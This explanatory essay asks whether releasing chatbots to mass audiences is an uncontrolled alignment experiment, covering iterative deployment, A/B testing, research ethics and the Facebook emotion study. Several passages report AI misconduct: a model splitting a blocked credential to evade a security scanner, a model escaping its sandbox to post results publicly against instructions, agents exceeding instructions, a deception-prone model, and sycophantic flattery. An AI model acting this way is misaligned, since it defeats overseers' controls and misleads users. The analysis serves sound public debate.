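# Releasing AI chatbots to mass audiences as an uncontrolled experiment on alignment

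## How a chatbot is changed and released, and what makes something an experiment

An AI chatbot answers messages in ordinary language using a language model, a system that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict which words come next. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Meta change these models several times a year, and each change can affect how the chatbot treats people, including how readily it agrees with them, what advice it offers and when it refuses. The companies test a new version before they release it, but they also learn a good deal about it afterwards from the hundreds of millions of people who use it. Critics of this practice, and some of its defenders, call it an experiment on the public. Whether the word fits depends on how a release works and which kind of experiment the speaker has in mind.

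### Alignment, and why the code does not reveal it

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system behaves as its makers intend and in its users' interest. These two aims can conflict. A company may want a chatbot that keeps people subscribed, but such a chatbot may do little for a user who would be better off closing the app. Models can also show what researchers call sycophancy, a tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or of the users' own interests. Someone who shows a chatbot a weak business plan and is told it is brilliant may well rate the answer highly.

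An engineer can usually find the lines of code that determine what ordinary software does in a given situation, but a language model has no such lines. Its code mostly describes how to combine the user's words with the model's parameters arithmetically, and its behaviour depends on those parameters. A model has billions of parameters or more, which training sets through a very long series of small adjustments. No programmer writes a rule about agreeing with upset users, and a blunt version of a model and a fawning one can run on identical code. Researchers can link some patterns inside models to particular behaviours, but they cannot yet predict from the parameters how a model will act in every conversation.

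Developers study a chatbot's behaviour by running the model and examining its answers. The same message can produce different answers, and the answer also depends on the earlier conversation and anything the system has stored about the user. Any test therefore covers only a sample of the possible situations.

### From training to rollback

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which the company published after withdrawing an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users, describes the stages a new version goes through. An update begins with post-training, which follows a model's initial learning from text and shapes how it answers. Developers first train the model to imitate good responses written by people or by existing models. In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and the training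 procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring kinds of response more likely.

A reward signal is one such score. One signal might rate whether an answer is correct, another whether it is safe, another whether users like it. The relative weight of the signals matters as much as the choice of them, as a simplified example shows. Suppose the total reward is a weighted sum of accuracy and user approval:

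R = w × accuracy + (1 − w) × approval

In a simplified example, training scores each answer on accuracy, with weight w, and approval, with weight 1 − w. An honest answer scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.95. If w is 0.8, the honest answer has the higher total, 0.82 to 0.67. If w is 0.4, the flattering answer does, 0.81 to 0.66. The order changes at w = 0.6, so developers can train a model to flatter without intending to. Real training involves many more signals, and developers cannot simply calculate where the order changes. OpenAI also develops many small adjustments separately and then combines them in one model, which can behave in ways that none of the separate tests showed.

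The company then tests the candidate model. Some tests are automated sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and conversation. Staff also talk to the model to judge how it comes across, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Safety tests check for dangerous abilities and harmful answers. In spring 2025, the safety tests that could block an OpenAI launch dealt mainly with malicious users, while tests for deception and confident falsehoods were used more to track progress. OpenAI then promised to let behaviour problems block a launch too.

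Such tests can stop a release. OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release a model named GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model was more prone to deception than its predecessors and more inclined to overstep its instructions in pursuit of a task (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). OpenAI both set the standard and judged whether the model met it, an arrangement Jackson objects to.

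A candidate that passes goes to a small share of users in an A/B test, in which the company randomly assigns users to different versions of a product and compares their behaviour. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two side-by-side answers people prefer, and patterns of use. In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people had done what they came for, and that it watched whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly. Return visits are an ambiguous measure, because people who find the chatbot useful and people who have come to depend on it unhealthily both return.

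Rollout, the release to users at large, often happens in stages. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), subscribers to several paid plans got GPT-6 in ChatGPT's main chat window on 7 October 2026, and users on the Free and Go plans began getting it the next day. Those paid plans ran on GPT-6 Sol, and the Free and Go plans ran on GPT-6 Luna. These are default models, which answer unless the user picks another. When a company changes a default, it changes the chatbot for everyone who never picks a model.

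A company can also change a chatbot's behaviour without any training by editing the system prompt. This is a set of written instructions, such as to keep answers short or avoid flattery, that the company places before every conversation, usually hidden from the user. An edit takes effect quickly, so it is a useful first fix when a new version behaves badly. A rollback, which restores the earlier version, is a more complete fix. One took OpenAI about 24 hours in 2025.

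### How many people a release reaches

ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users at the start of December 2026, over 100 million of them paying, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's reporting. It had 900 million weekly users in February. The Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in August, according to Google's *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month* (2026), though a monthly count includes occasional users whom a weekly count misses. At this scale, even a change that harmed only one in 10,000 ChatGPT users would harm about 120,000 people.

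In autumn 2026 two of the largest companies also released consumer agents, which act on the user's behalf instead of only answering as a chatbot does. Meta launched its agent, Muse, on 8 September for adults in the United States. It can send email, book travel, fill in forms and negotiate for its user, according to ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026). CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts within a month and a half.

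The number of accounts overstates how many people regularly use Muse. A few weeks after the launch, just over 3 million people a week gave the agent at least one instruction, according to internal Meta data in The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that about a quarter of the people who had created a Muse used it every day, and that Meta was building capacity to serve more than a billion people over the next few years (Сизов, 2026, *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*).

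OpenAI introduced its own agents, called Dots, on 29 September. Each has its own computer in the cloud, works around the clock and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026). Dots went first to subscribers on expensive plans, and on 2 December OpenAI opened them to the cheaper Plus plan worldwide. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives examples of what a Dot might do, such as spotting an unexpected rise in an internet bill and looking for a better deal, or noticing that a recently bought television has dropped in price and requesting a refund once the user approves. Plus subscribers in the United States can also let a Dot complete purchases with their approval.

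A chatbot's bad answer does harm through the person who reads it, but after a faulty update an agent can directly harm others who never signed up for anything, such as a shop, an employer or the recipient of an email. Rollback also repairs less with an agent, because restoring the old model does not unsend the messages it has already sent.

### Four things that "experiment" can mean

In a randomised trial, researchers assign people by chance to receive an intervention or not, and compare the groups. If Y₁ is how a person fares with the new version of a chatbot, and Y₀ is how the same person would have fared with the old one, the effect on that person is Y₁ − Y₀. Nobody can observe this difference, because the person uses one version or the other. But if chance alone decides who gets which version, two large groups will resemble each other in everything else, and the difference between their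 average outcomes estimates the average effect. Researchers running such a trial normally also decide in advance what they will measure, obtain the participants' agreement and publish the result.

An A/B test uses the same statistics and can be just as sound a way to find causes. But a company runs it to decide about a product, picks measures that suit the decision, often does not tell users which version they have, and rarely publishes the results. The test can detect only effects on what the company measures, and an average can improve while a small number of people fare much worse.

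In a natural experiment no researcher assigns anybody. Some outside circumstance, such as a border or a legal deadline, divides people in a way that has little to do with the outcome, and researchers make use of the division. They might compare how a measure of wellbeing changed among users in a country that received a product with how it changed over the same months in a country that did not:

effect ≈ (change where the product arrived) − (change where it did not)

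The estimate is only as good as the assumption that both countries would otherwise have moved in parallel.

In the loosest sense, an experiment is an intervention with uncertain results and no comparison group, which is what people usually mean by an uncontrolled experiment. The company changes the chatbot for everyone and watches what happens. It can compare the weeks before and after the change, but other things also change in that time, including the users. ChatGPT gained 200 million weekly users in two months of 2026, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), so an average taken in November describes a noticeably different population from one taken in September.

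Merely watching users is not an experiment in any of these senses. In September 2026 OpenAI changed a default so that ChatGPT could, for most purposes, draw on newly connected health data without asking each time. It explained that more than 70 percent of the feature's users had already chosen to allow this. Counting those users was observation, but changing the default was an intervention, and it applied to people who might have chosen otherwise.

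One release can contain several kinds of experiment, as the launch of Dots did. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the start was limited partly because of the computing power Dots need and partly to learn how people use them. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) reported that OpenAI tried Dots on some Plus subscribers in November before giving them to the rest. Subscribers in Europe waited until December because regulatory approval took longer there.

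| Stage of the Dots release | Possible comparison group | Kind of experiment |
|---|---|---|
| From 29 September: Pro subscribers in the US and other markets, but not in Europe | Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland | Natural experiment |
| November: a selection of Plus subscribers | The remaining Plus subscribers | A/B test if OpenAI chose them at random and compared the groups; otherwise a pilot |
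| 2 December: all Plus subscribers worldwide | None on that plan | Intervention without a comparison group |

The November stage would have been a full randomised trial only if OpenAI had chosen at random among willing subscribers and decided beforehand which outcomes to report. Altman's wish to learn does not by itself make a release an experiment, since a company can hope to learn from a release without a comparison group. The European delay created a comparison group that OpenAI had not planned, though hardly anyone outside the company has the data to use it.

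People who agree on these facts still disagree about what companies should do. Defenders of iterative deployment, the policy of releasing successive systems to learn from their use and correct them, argue that private testing cannot replace contact with the public. Critics who draw on research ethics object that a company studying how its changes affect people is doing research on them and needs their consent. Defenders of A/B testing answer that companies will change their products anyway, and that testing a change on a few users is better than making it for everyone untested. Others accept that release is a social experiment and ask under what conditions a company may responsibly run one. Much of the disagreement depends on further questions of fact: how much testing can find before release, what companies record afterwards and who else can see it, how many users are harmed, and whether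 incidents change how the next model is trained. The remaining question is who, besides the company, can oversee or stop a release.

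## The view that public release is the way to learn

Defenders of iterative deployment want companies to release AI systems early, while the systems are still fairly weak and their failures do little harm. OpenAI has developed this view over several years. Altman wrote in OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025) that the policy was "one of our best decisions ever" and had become the industry standard.

### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

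The policy began with GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but withheld the full version for fear that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. It published a much smaller version instead, calling this an "experiment in responsible disclosure" in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). Three larger versions followed over nine months, ending with the full model. OpenAI called this a staged release and explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that the gaps between versions left time to analyse risks, and that findings from the smaller models could guide decisions about the larger ones.

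OpenAI and its partners used those gaps for research. Cornell University researchers asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10, and the score rose only from 6.72 for the second-largest model to 6.91 for the largest. OpenAI said this small difference made it more inclined to publish the largest model (*GPT-2 1.5B release*). A team at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI had also said beforehand that a partner's finding, or misuse of the version already public, might change its plans (*GPT-2 6-month follow-up*). By November it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it admitted that it could not know of every threat.

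ChatGPT followed on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". In the announcement, OpenAI (2022) described it as the latest step in its iterative deployment and asked users to report problems it did not yet know about, with a chance to win up to $500 in credits. According to an account quoted by Willison (2023), employees bet on how many people would try it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. A million people tried it within five days, whereas OpenAI had spent months studying each stage of GPT-2's release before moving to the next. Many employees, including some in safety roles, did not realise that ChatGPT had launched.

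### The argument

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from February 2023, discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. The company wanted to minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios, in which society encounters very powerful AI all at once and has no earlier mistakes to learn from. It added that planning without experience was hard because most expert predictions in the field had been wrong. Two months later, it wrote in *Our approach to AI safety* that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab".

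The fullest statement of this view is OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from early 2025, which contrasts two pictures of how AI develops. If AGI arrives in a sudden leap, developers can learn little about it from today's systems, and can only practise by treating weak systems with exaggerated caution. If it arrives through a series of gradually more useful systems, developers learn from each one how to make the next one safe. OpenAI accepts the second picture, and concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) adds that society needs time to understand and absorb each new level of capability, and that iterative deployment is not the company's only safety strategy.

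The argument has four premises:

1. Tests cannot foresee all the ways in which people will use a system.
2. Small failures now cost less than large failures later.
3. Society needs time to adapt to AI, and adapts best by using it.
4. Developers use what they learn from one system to make the next one safer.

The argument also appeals to people outside the company. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* sympathetically restates the view that it is easier to prepare for problems such as alignment and unemployment with concrete AI systems to think about. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi called the 2025 statement good given its assumptions, but strongly disagreed with several of them.

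### What a laboratory cannot show

The claim about tests has the best support. *LLMs beyond the lab* (Mollen, 2025) examines the two main ways of learning about a language model before people put it to real use. One is the benchmark, a standard set of tasks on which researchers score models. Benchmarks test for abilities that researchers already know about, and a good score may not carry over to an office or a school. A test of "fairness" may measure something other than fairness, and no test of a model alone can show how it will affect employment. The other way is forecasting, in which experts try to predict a technology's effects. This is difficult because the effects depend on how people and institutions respond, and forecasters may focus on gripping scenarios and neglect more likely ones.

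Mollen argues that both methods work less well for language models than for most technologies, because the models are opaque and a larger model may do things that a smaller version could not. Researchers dispute whether such jumps are real or come from the way they measure performance. The dispute hardly affects Mollen's argument, since either way nobody can list everything a new model can do.

The underlying problem is the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know how it will affect society. By the time they know, so many people and institutions depend on it that changing it is difficult. Iterative deployment produces knowledge early, but releasing a chatbot to a billion people also speeds up this dependence. To escape the dilemma, a company needs to learn faster than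 its users come to rely on the product, and a small release helps more with that than a large one.

Mollen's own examples are mostly small. New York City's public schools tried out language models for planning lessons, and one research team tested phishing emails on 112 Harvard students. Mollen also draws on the philosopher Ibo van de Poel, who argues that closely watched trials keep harm limited because they are small. The case for studying AI in real use is therefore strong, but it does not by itself justify releasing a chatbot to everyone. (Mollen also has ethical objections to such research, for instance that people may not know they are part of it.)

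OpenAI's records also support this view. OpenAI gave outside developers access to GPT-3 from 2020, expecting people to misuse the model mainly for political disinformation. It stopped hundreds of people and groups who were misusing the model, but many had other aims, such as promoting dubious medical products or role-playing racist fantasies (*Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022)). OpenAI had also capped the length of the model's answers because earlier propagandists had written long texts, but a pilot study found that the cap had little effect on rule-breaking. Laboratory tests seem unlikely to have revealed any of this. However, GPT-3 began as a private trial, and developers had to join a waiting list for most of that period.

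In 2026, OpenAI let some of its staff use a model that could work alone for long periods, and they found failures that the company's tests had missed. In one case, after a security scanner blocked the model from using a login credential, the model split the credential into two disguised pieces to avoid detection and put them back together later. The company paused access and, in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), presented the episode as evidence for iterative deployment. It is good evidence that use reveals what tests miss, but the users were OpenAI's own employees rather than the public.

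### Whether early failures are small

Early failures are a tolerable way to learn only if they do little harm, people notice them soon and the company can undo them. The update that made ChatGPT flatter its users in April 2025 met these conditions only in part. People noticed quickly because they could see the flattery in the answers, and OpenAI restored the older version. But ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of the chatbot changes over time. A fault that slowly makes people more dependent would be much harder to spot, because each answer might look fine and the people affected might like the product.

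Undoing a failure can also be harder than switching a model off. During the internal trial in 2026, OpenAI told its model to post some results only to an internal chat, but the test materials included an instruction to post them on the public site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a hole in the barrier around it and posted them there. OpenAI quickly closed the post and the leak did no obvious damage, but other researchers had already seen the method and used it in their own work.

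The argument also depends on each new system being a small step from the last. Robert Trager, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, said that iterative deployment works best when a company releases often and changes little each time (Nolan 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). He doubted that OpenAI's systems would always differ so little. OpenAI acknowledges that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. In September 2026 it judged that Astra, its most capable model, could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step (*Path to Astra*). Astra was the first model it had placed at that level of danger, so experience with earlier models gives limited guidance about it.

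The same article reports a dispute about the lessons of GPT-2's release. In its 2025 statement, OpenAI attributed its 2019 caution to the belief that AGI would come suddenly. Miles Brundage, who worked on the release and later led policy research at the company, replied that none of the caution rested on that belief. OpenAI's 2019 announcement supports him, since the company gave misuse as its reason and did not mention AGI. Brundage worried more that a company that remembers its past caution as a mistake may come to demand overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before it delays anything.

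Altman wrote in April 2026 that the worry about GPT-2 was "obviously in retrospect" misplaced, but he credited that worry with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment. The lack of known misuse suggests that the model was less dangerous than OpenAI feared, but it doesn't show that the caution was unreasonable in 2019, when nobody had that evidence.

Mollen doubts the last premise, that developers use what they learn. A manufacturer can redesign a toaster after an accident, but a language model has no faulty part to replace, and Mollen thinks monitoring may lead at best to a recall. OpenAI's experience in 2026 suggests this is too pessimistic. The company turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that checks whole sequences of actions instead of one action at a time. When OpenAI replayed situations where the model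 had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. OpenAI was assessing its own repairs and published no catch rate, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

### When competitors set the pace

A company that releases models in order to learn should leave enough time between releases to do so. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) estimates that substantial research on a system's effects on society takes several weeks, months or sometimes years. OpenAI's list of releases for autumn 2026 shows much shorter gaps. It introduced GPT-6 Sol on 22 September and the upgraded GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September, began rolling out GPT-6 to ChatGPT users worldwide on 7 October, and added GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October. Frequent releases fit Trager's condition if each changes little, but they make slow harms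 hard to trace, because someone who grows more isolated over three months may have talked to several models in that time.

Competition helps explain the speed. OpenAI released ChatGPT partly because Altman hoped to beat a rival to market and partly to see how ordinary people would use it, according to Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*. When GPT-6 Astra began its phased release in September 2026, OpenAI said the model surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*). In 2023, OpenAI had written that it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the downsides, including "accelerating an unsafe race", came to outweigh the benefits.

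In one week of late September 2026, safety concerns evidently stopped one OpenAI product but did not slow the company's other launches. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after some of its agents exceeded their instructions, and that Altman had joined calls for the industry to slow down. The day after it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the company launched GPT-6.1 Sol and Dots, its answer to Meta's Muse (*Altman unveils 'always-on' AI agent after OpenAI shelves model over safety concerns*, AsiaOne, 2026).

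Google called its early chatbot an experiment, though apparently for a different reason. Some employees told Bloomberg in 2023 that they thought it was not ready for wide release, and that Google's leaders had decided the public might forgive the faults of new products if the company called them "experiments". Raicu, who directs an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, quotes the report in *This Is An Experimental Blog Post* and describes the word as a kind of talisman against liability. Raicu then jokes about scientists who release woolly mammoths into cities and porcelain shops because laboratories and zoos could not show how the animals would behave there. The scientists are right about the limits of laboratories and zoos, but those limits are a poor reason to release the animals.

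Anthropic also accepts that society needs time, but draws a different conclusion. In June 2026 its researchers wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily stop developing the most advanced AI, so that institutions and alignment research could keep up (IT之家's *奥尔特曼宣布OpenAI进入第三发展阶段* (2026)). The same month, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international body that could slow development when necessary. Both companies seem to recognise that gradual release gives society time to adapt only if it is not too fast.

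### Choosing the size of the audience

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because it was unusually good at hacking. US government agencies and private companies used it to find and repair security flaws, according to Jaano Junction's *'Too Dangerous to Release' Is Becoming AI's New Normal*. In June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model (Anthropic, 2026, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*). People had therefore used Mythos Preview for real work for two months without public access. OpenAI's 2025 statement also allows for releasing risky models only to trusted users.

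Restricting access may exclude scientists outside American institutions because, as Steph Batalis of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology points out, it is harder to decide who counts as a legitimate researcher there. Defenders of public release also argue that a narrow release teaches little about ordinary users. Security engineers who ask a model to examine software are unlikely to tell it about their marriages late at night, so their use will not show how it treats people who do.

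This is a good reason to include ordinary people in a trial, but it does not show that the trial must include everyone. Suppose again that a change harms one user in 10,000. The chance that a trial of n randomly chosen users includes at least one such case is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

If a change to a chatbot harms one user in 10,000, a trial with 1,000 users has about a 10 percent chance of including at least one case, and a trial with 30,000 has about a 95 percent chance. The change would harm about three people in the larger trial, compared with about 120,000 if every ChatGPT user got it at once. For a harm that strikes one person in a million, a trial would need about three million users to have the same 95 percent chance. The calculation assumes that the harm appears before the trial ends and that somebody recognises it, which is a lot to assume when people also suffer crises unrelated to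 chatbots.

A trial with scattered volunteers would not show how chatbots affect whole institutions. Teachers may have to change the homework they set if every pupil in a school has a chatbot, but they have little reason to if only a few do. A company could still learn a good deal by starting with a few whole schools.

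## The view that release is research on people without their consent

A psychologist at an American university who wanted to test a chatbot in a few schools would first need approval from an ethics board, which reviews research on people before it starts. The board would normally expect the pupils and their parents to agree as well. A company that changes the chatbot those pupils already use needs neither. Critics who draw on research ethics see no good reason for the difference. Like the psychologist, the company changes something in people's lives, records how they respond and learns from the result, but it does so with far more people.

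Linnet Taylor, who studies data governance at Tilburg University, makes this argument in *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. Taylor calls generative AI an extreme case of "unregulated experimentation-as-innovation". Many software companies now keep products in "continual beta", a test phase that never ends, instead of releasing finished versions at intervals, and their business comes to depend on having a population to observe. Taylor compares this with trials of biometric and payment systems in refugee camps, and with schemes that house families rent-free in exchange for joining permanent marketing research.

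In a refugee camp, an outsider can see who the subjects are. They are harder to identify with generative AI, which also affects people who never use it, such as a judge who receives a brief that cites invented cases. Taylor therefore wants regulators to widen their definition of an experiment beyond trials on a single visible group, and objects to rules that leave individuals responsible for their own safety. The wider definition describes the problem well but makes consent harder to apply, because nobody can get consent from every member of a society. For this reason, some philosophers look for conditions other than individual consent.

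A narrower argument about OpenAI's 2023 release of GPT-4 fits research ethics more closely. ChatGPT had over 100 million users by then. They told it about their illnesses and test results, and OpenAI could use what they wrote to improve its models and to learn how people behave with them. An academic who collected such material from even ten people to draw general conclusions would have needed an ethics board's approval, but OpenAI announced no such review.

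Some people who hold this view want consent forms to warn users that their data might help build systems that take their jobs or spread propaganda. This goes beyond what research ethics requires. Under US rules, review boards are supposed to weigh the risks to participants and disregard the long-range effects of applying what researchers learn.

### What research ethics requires, and why

A doctor treating a patient is supposed to do what is best for the patient. A researcher also wants knowledge, and what is best for the study may not be best for the person in it. The main codes of research ethics are meant to protect people from this conflict, and several were written after cases in which researchers had ignored it.

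*The Nuremberg Code* dates from 1947, when an American tribunal tried doctors who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners. Its first principle is that the subject's voluntary consent is "absolutely essential". People must be free to refuse, and they must know the experiment's purpose, methods, duration and foreseeable dangers before they decide. The person running the experiment is personally responsible for ensuring this. Under other principles, the experiment should produce useful results that no other method could provide, subjects may leave if they feel unable to continue, and the scientist must be ready to stop if injury, disability or death seems likely.

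The World Medical Association adopted the Declaration of Helsinki in 1964 to guide doctors who do research. It allows a representative to consent for someone who cannot, and it places the participant's interests above those of science and society. A 1975 revision added review by an independent committee.

In the United States, public outrage over the Tuskegee study led to further rules. For four decades the Public Health Service had studied untreated syphilis in poor Black men, and had withheld effective treatment after it became generally available. A national commission then wrote *The Belmont Report* (1979), which rests on three principles. Respect for persons means letting people decide for themselves and protecting those who are less able to. Beneficence means avoiding harm and weighing risks against benefits. Justice concerns who bears the risks and who benefits. The commission noted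 that in the nineteenth century research subjects were mostly poor patients on hospital wards, while private patients received the better care that resulted.

The Common Rule, a regulation that fifteen US agencies had adopted by 2014, turned these principles into procedures. An ethics board, called an institutional review board (IRB), must approve a study in advance. Researchers must normally explain its purpose, procedures and foreseeable risks, name someone who can answer questions, and make clear that nobody has to take part.

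### Whether a chatbot update meets the definition

The Common Rule defines research as "a systematic investigation, including research development, testing, and evaluation" that is "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge" (Code of Federal Regulations, *Definitions for purposes of this policy*, 2020). A human subject is a living person about whom an investigator obtains information through intervention or interaction, or whose identifiable private information the investigator obtains or uses. Intervention includes "manipulations of the subject or the subject's environment" for research purposes.

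| Part of the definition | Silent update for every user | A/B test | Published study of user logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic investigation | Doubtful if the company only waits for complaints; likely if it plans what to measure | Yes | Yes |
| Designed for generalizable knowledge | Usually not, if the aim is a better product | Depends on the question behind the test | Usually yes |
| Human subjects | Only if the company makes the change for research purposes or studies identifiable chats | Yes, if the test has a research purpose | Yes, if researchers can readily identify the users |
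| Likely result | Usually outside the definition | Disputed | Often inside it |

Most of the disagreement is about generalizable knowledge. A company that compares two versions of a chatbot to decide which one to release learns about its own product. If it designs the comparison to find out whether flattery makes lonely people more dependent, it is studying people, and the answer would interest anyone who builds chatbots. Both tests might use the same software and the same users. The definition of research depends on what an investigation is designed to do, so writing about the first test later or keeping the second test's results secret does not change which one counts as research.

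The Code of Federal Regulations exempts four kinds of activity: journalism and scholarship about particular individuals, public health surveillance, criminal investigation, and national security operations. Product testing is not on the list, so a company has to argue that its purpose is not to produce generalizable knowledge. The case for iterative deployment weakens that argument, because learning from one system how to make the next one safe sounds much like seeking such knowledge. OpenAI could reply that it learns only about its own products. That is plausible for a change in formatting, but less so for a study of how people become attached to chatbots.

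The Belmont Report gives companies some support, since it says that a new or untested procedure does not automatically count as research. But it also recommends that doctors begin formal research on radically new procedures at an early stage, to find out whether they are safe and effective.

A silent update is not ordinary practice in the commission's sense either. By "practice" the commission meant treatment intended solely to benefit an individual patient or client, but companies also change chatbots for commercial reasons. In *The emerging ethics divide*, Metcalf and Crawford (2016) argue that the distinction between research and practice does not carry over cleanly from medicine to data science. A chatbot update can be neither research nor practice in the commission's sense and still affect someone's health.

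Researchers who study chat logs can remove account names, but people often mention their employer, town or doctor, and a few such details may identify them. The rule also counts communication between an investigator and a subject as interaction. It was presumably written with human investigators in mind, and it is unclear whether a conversation with an investigator's chatbot would qualify.

### Facebook's experiment and the gap in the law

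The best-known dispute over research on users began with an experiment that Facebook ran for one week in January 2012. *Why Can't We Be Friends?* (Schroeder, 2016) describes how the company divided 689,003 people who used the site in English into four groups. Facebook filtered the News Feed, the stream of posts that users see when they open the site, removing posts with positive words for one group and posts with negative words for another. The other two groups were controls. Software then counted the emotional words in what everyone posted.

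People who saw fewer positive posts wrote fewer positive posts and more negative ones, and those who saw fewer negative posts did the opposite. The effects were slight. They were also changes in wording, and people may match the tone around them without feeling any different. A Facebook lawyer told Schroeder that the company had wanted to check reports that using the site made people less happy, which is a question about people in general as well as about a product.

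A Facebook employee and two researchers from Cornell University published the results in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in June 2014. They wrote that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy. After widespread protest, the journal published an expression of concern, which the site Retraction Watch reproduces in full. The editors noted that Facebook, as a private company, had no duty to follow the Common Rule when it collected the data, but they were concerned that it might not have fully respected informed consent and the chance to opt out.

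Cornell's ethics board had not reviewed the experiment, on the grounds that Facebook had conducted it independently and the Cornell professor involved saw only the results. James Grimmelmann and Leslie Meltzer Henry, law professors at the University of Maryland, rejected this reasoning in a July 2014 letter to the Federal Trade Commission. They wrote that the academics had helped design the study, and that if Cornell was right, any university researcher could escape review by having a company carry out the manipulation. Critics called this "IRB laundering". Facebook acknowledged that the subjects might have included minors.

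Grimmelmann and Henry cited a survey in which 57 percent of respondents who knew about the experiment would not have wanted someone they cared about to take part. They asked the commission to make Facebook obtain consent and set up independent review. Facebook said it now had a panel, drawn from 50 of its own experts, for research that went beyond routine product testing. Privacy regulators in Britain and France also made inquiries.

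The journal was right about the law. The Common Rule covers research that a US federal department conducts or supports, and institutions that do such research must promise in writing to follow it. Some institutions, as Cornell had, extend the promise to all their research, whoever funds it. A chatbot company that has made no such promise can study its users without IRB approval, and a federal grant for one project would not by itself subject its other work to the rule. Bill Clinton and others favoured extending the rule to everyone. According to *The Facebook study and the Common Rule*, the prevailing view was that this would be cumbersome and hard to enforce, especially since most of the additional studies would carry little risk.

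A 2002 Maryland law applies the federal regulations to all research conducted in the state, regardless of who funds it, as the Maryland Attorney General explains. In September 2014 Grimmelmann and Henry argued in a letter to the Attorney General that Facebook and the dating site OkCupid had broken this law, MediaPost reported. OkCupid had tested its matching system by misleading some users about how compatible they were with potential dates. The professors reasoned that both companies had done research on people without proper consent or a board's approval, and that the Maryland law applied even without federal funding. If they are right, the law could also apply to a chatbot release that counts as research, and a company would find it awkward to run separate updates for Maryland.

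The main objection concerns the word "research". The statute applies to "all research using a human subject" (FindLaw's *Maryland Code, Health-General § 13-2002*), but it takes its definition of research from the federal rules (FindLaw's *Maryland Code, Health-General § 13-2001*). It therefore drops the funding condition but covers no new kinds of activity. Techdirt's *Law Professor Claims Any Internet Company 'Research' On Users Without Review Board* argues that the two companies wanted to improve their services, not to produce generalizable knowledge. If improving a service counted as research, a website that tests two headlines or a company that asks shoppers which cola they prefer would need an ethics board.

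This is a good argument against reading the law to cover every A/B test. It is weaker for Facebook's experiment, which addressed a general question about emotions and was published in a scientific journal. The Maryland statute's sections on scope and definitions contain no exception for product testing, though Schroeder suggests that Facebook could rely on one. Facebook itself argued that neither the federal rule nor the state law was meant for this kind of research.

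Two practical obstacles remain. The law covers research conducted in Maryland, and it is debatable whether a California company conducts research there when one of its users lives in Baltimore. The Attorney General can ask a court to stop unlawful research, but not if a federal agency has decided the matter does not warrant investigation (Justia's *Maryland Health*). The dispute had not become a formal legal action when Schroeder wrote about it in 2016.

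### Koko and the bots on Reddit

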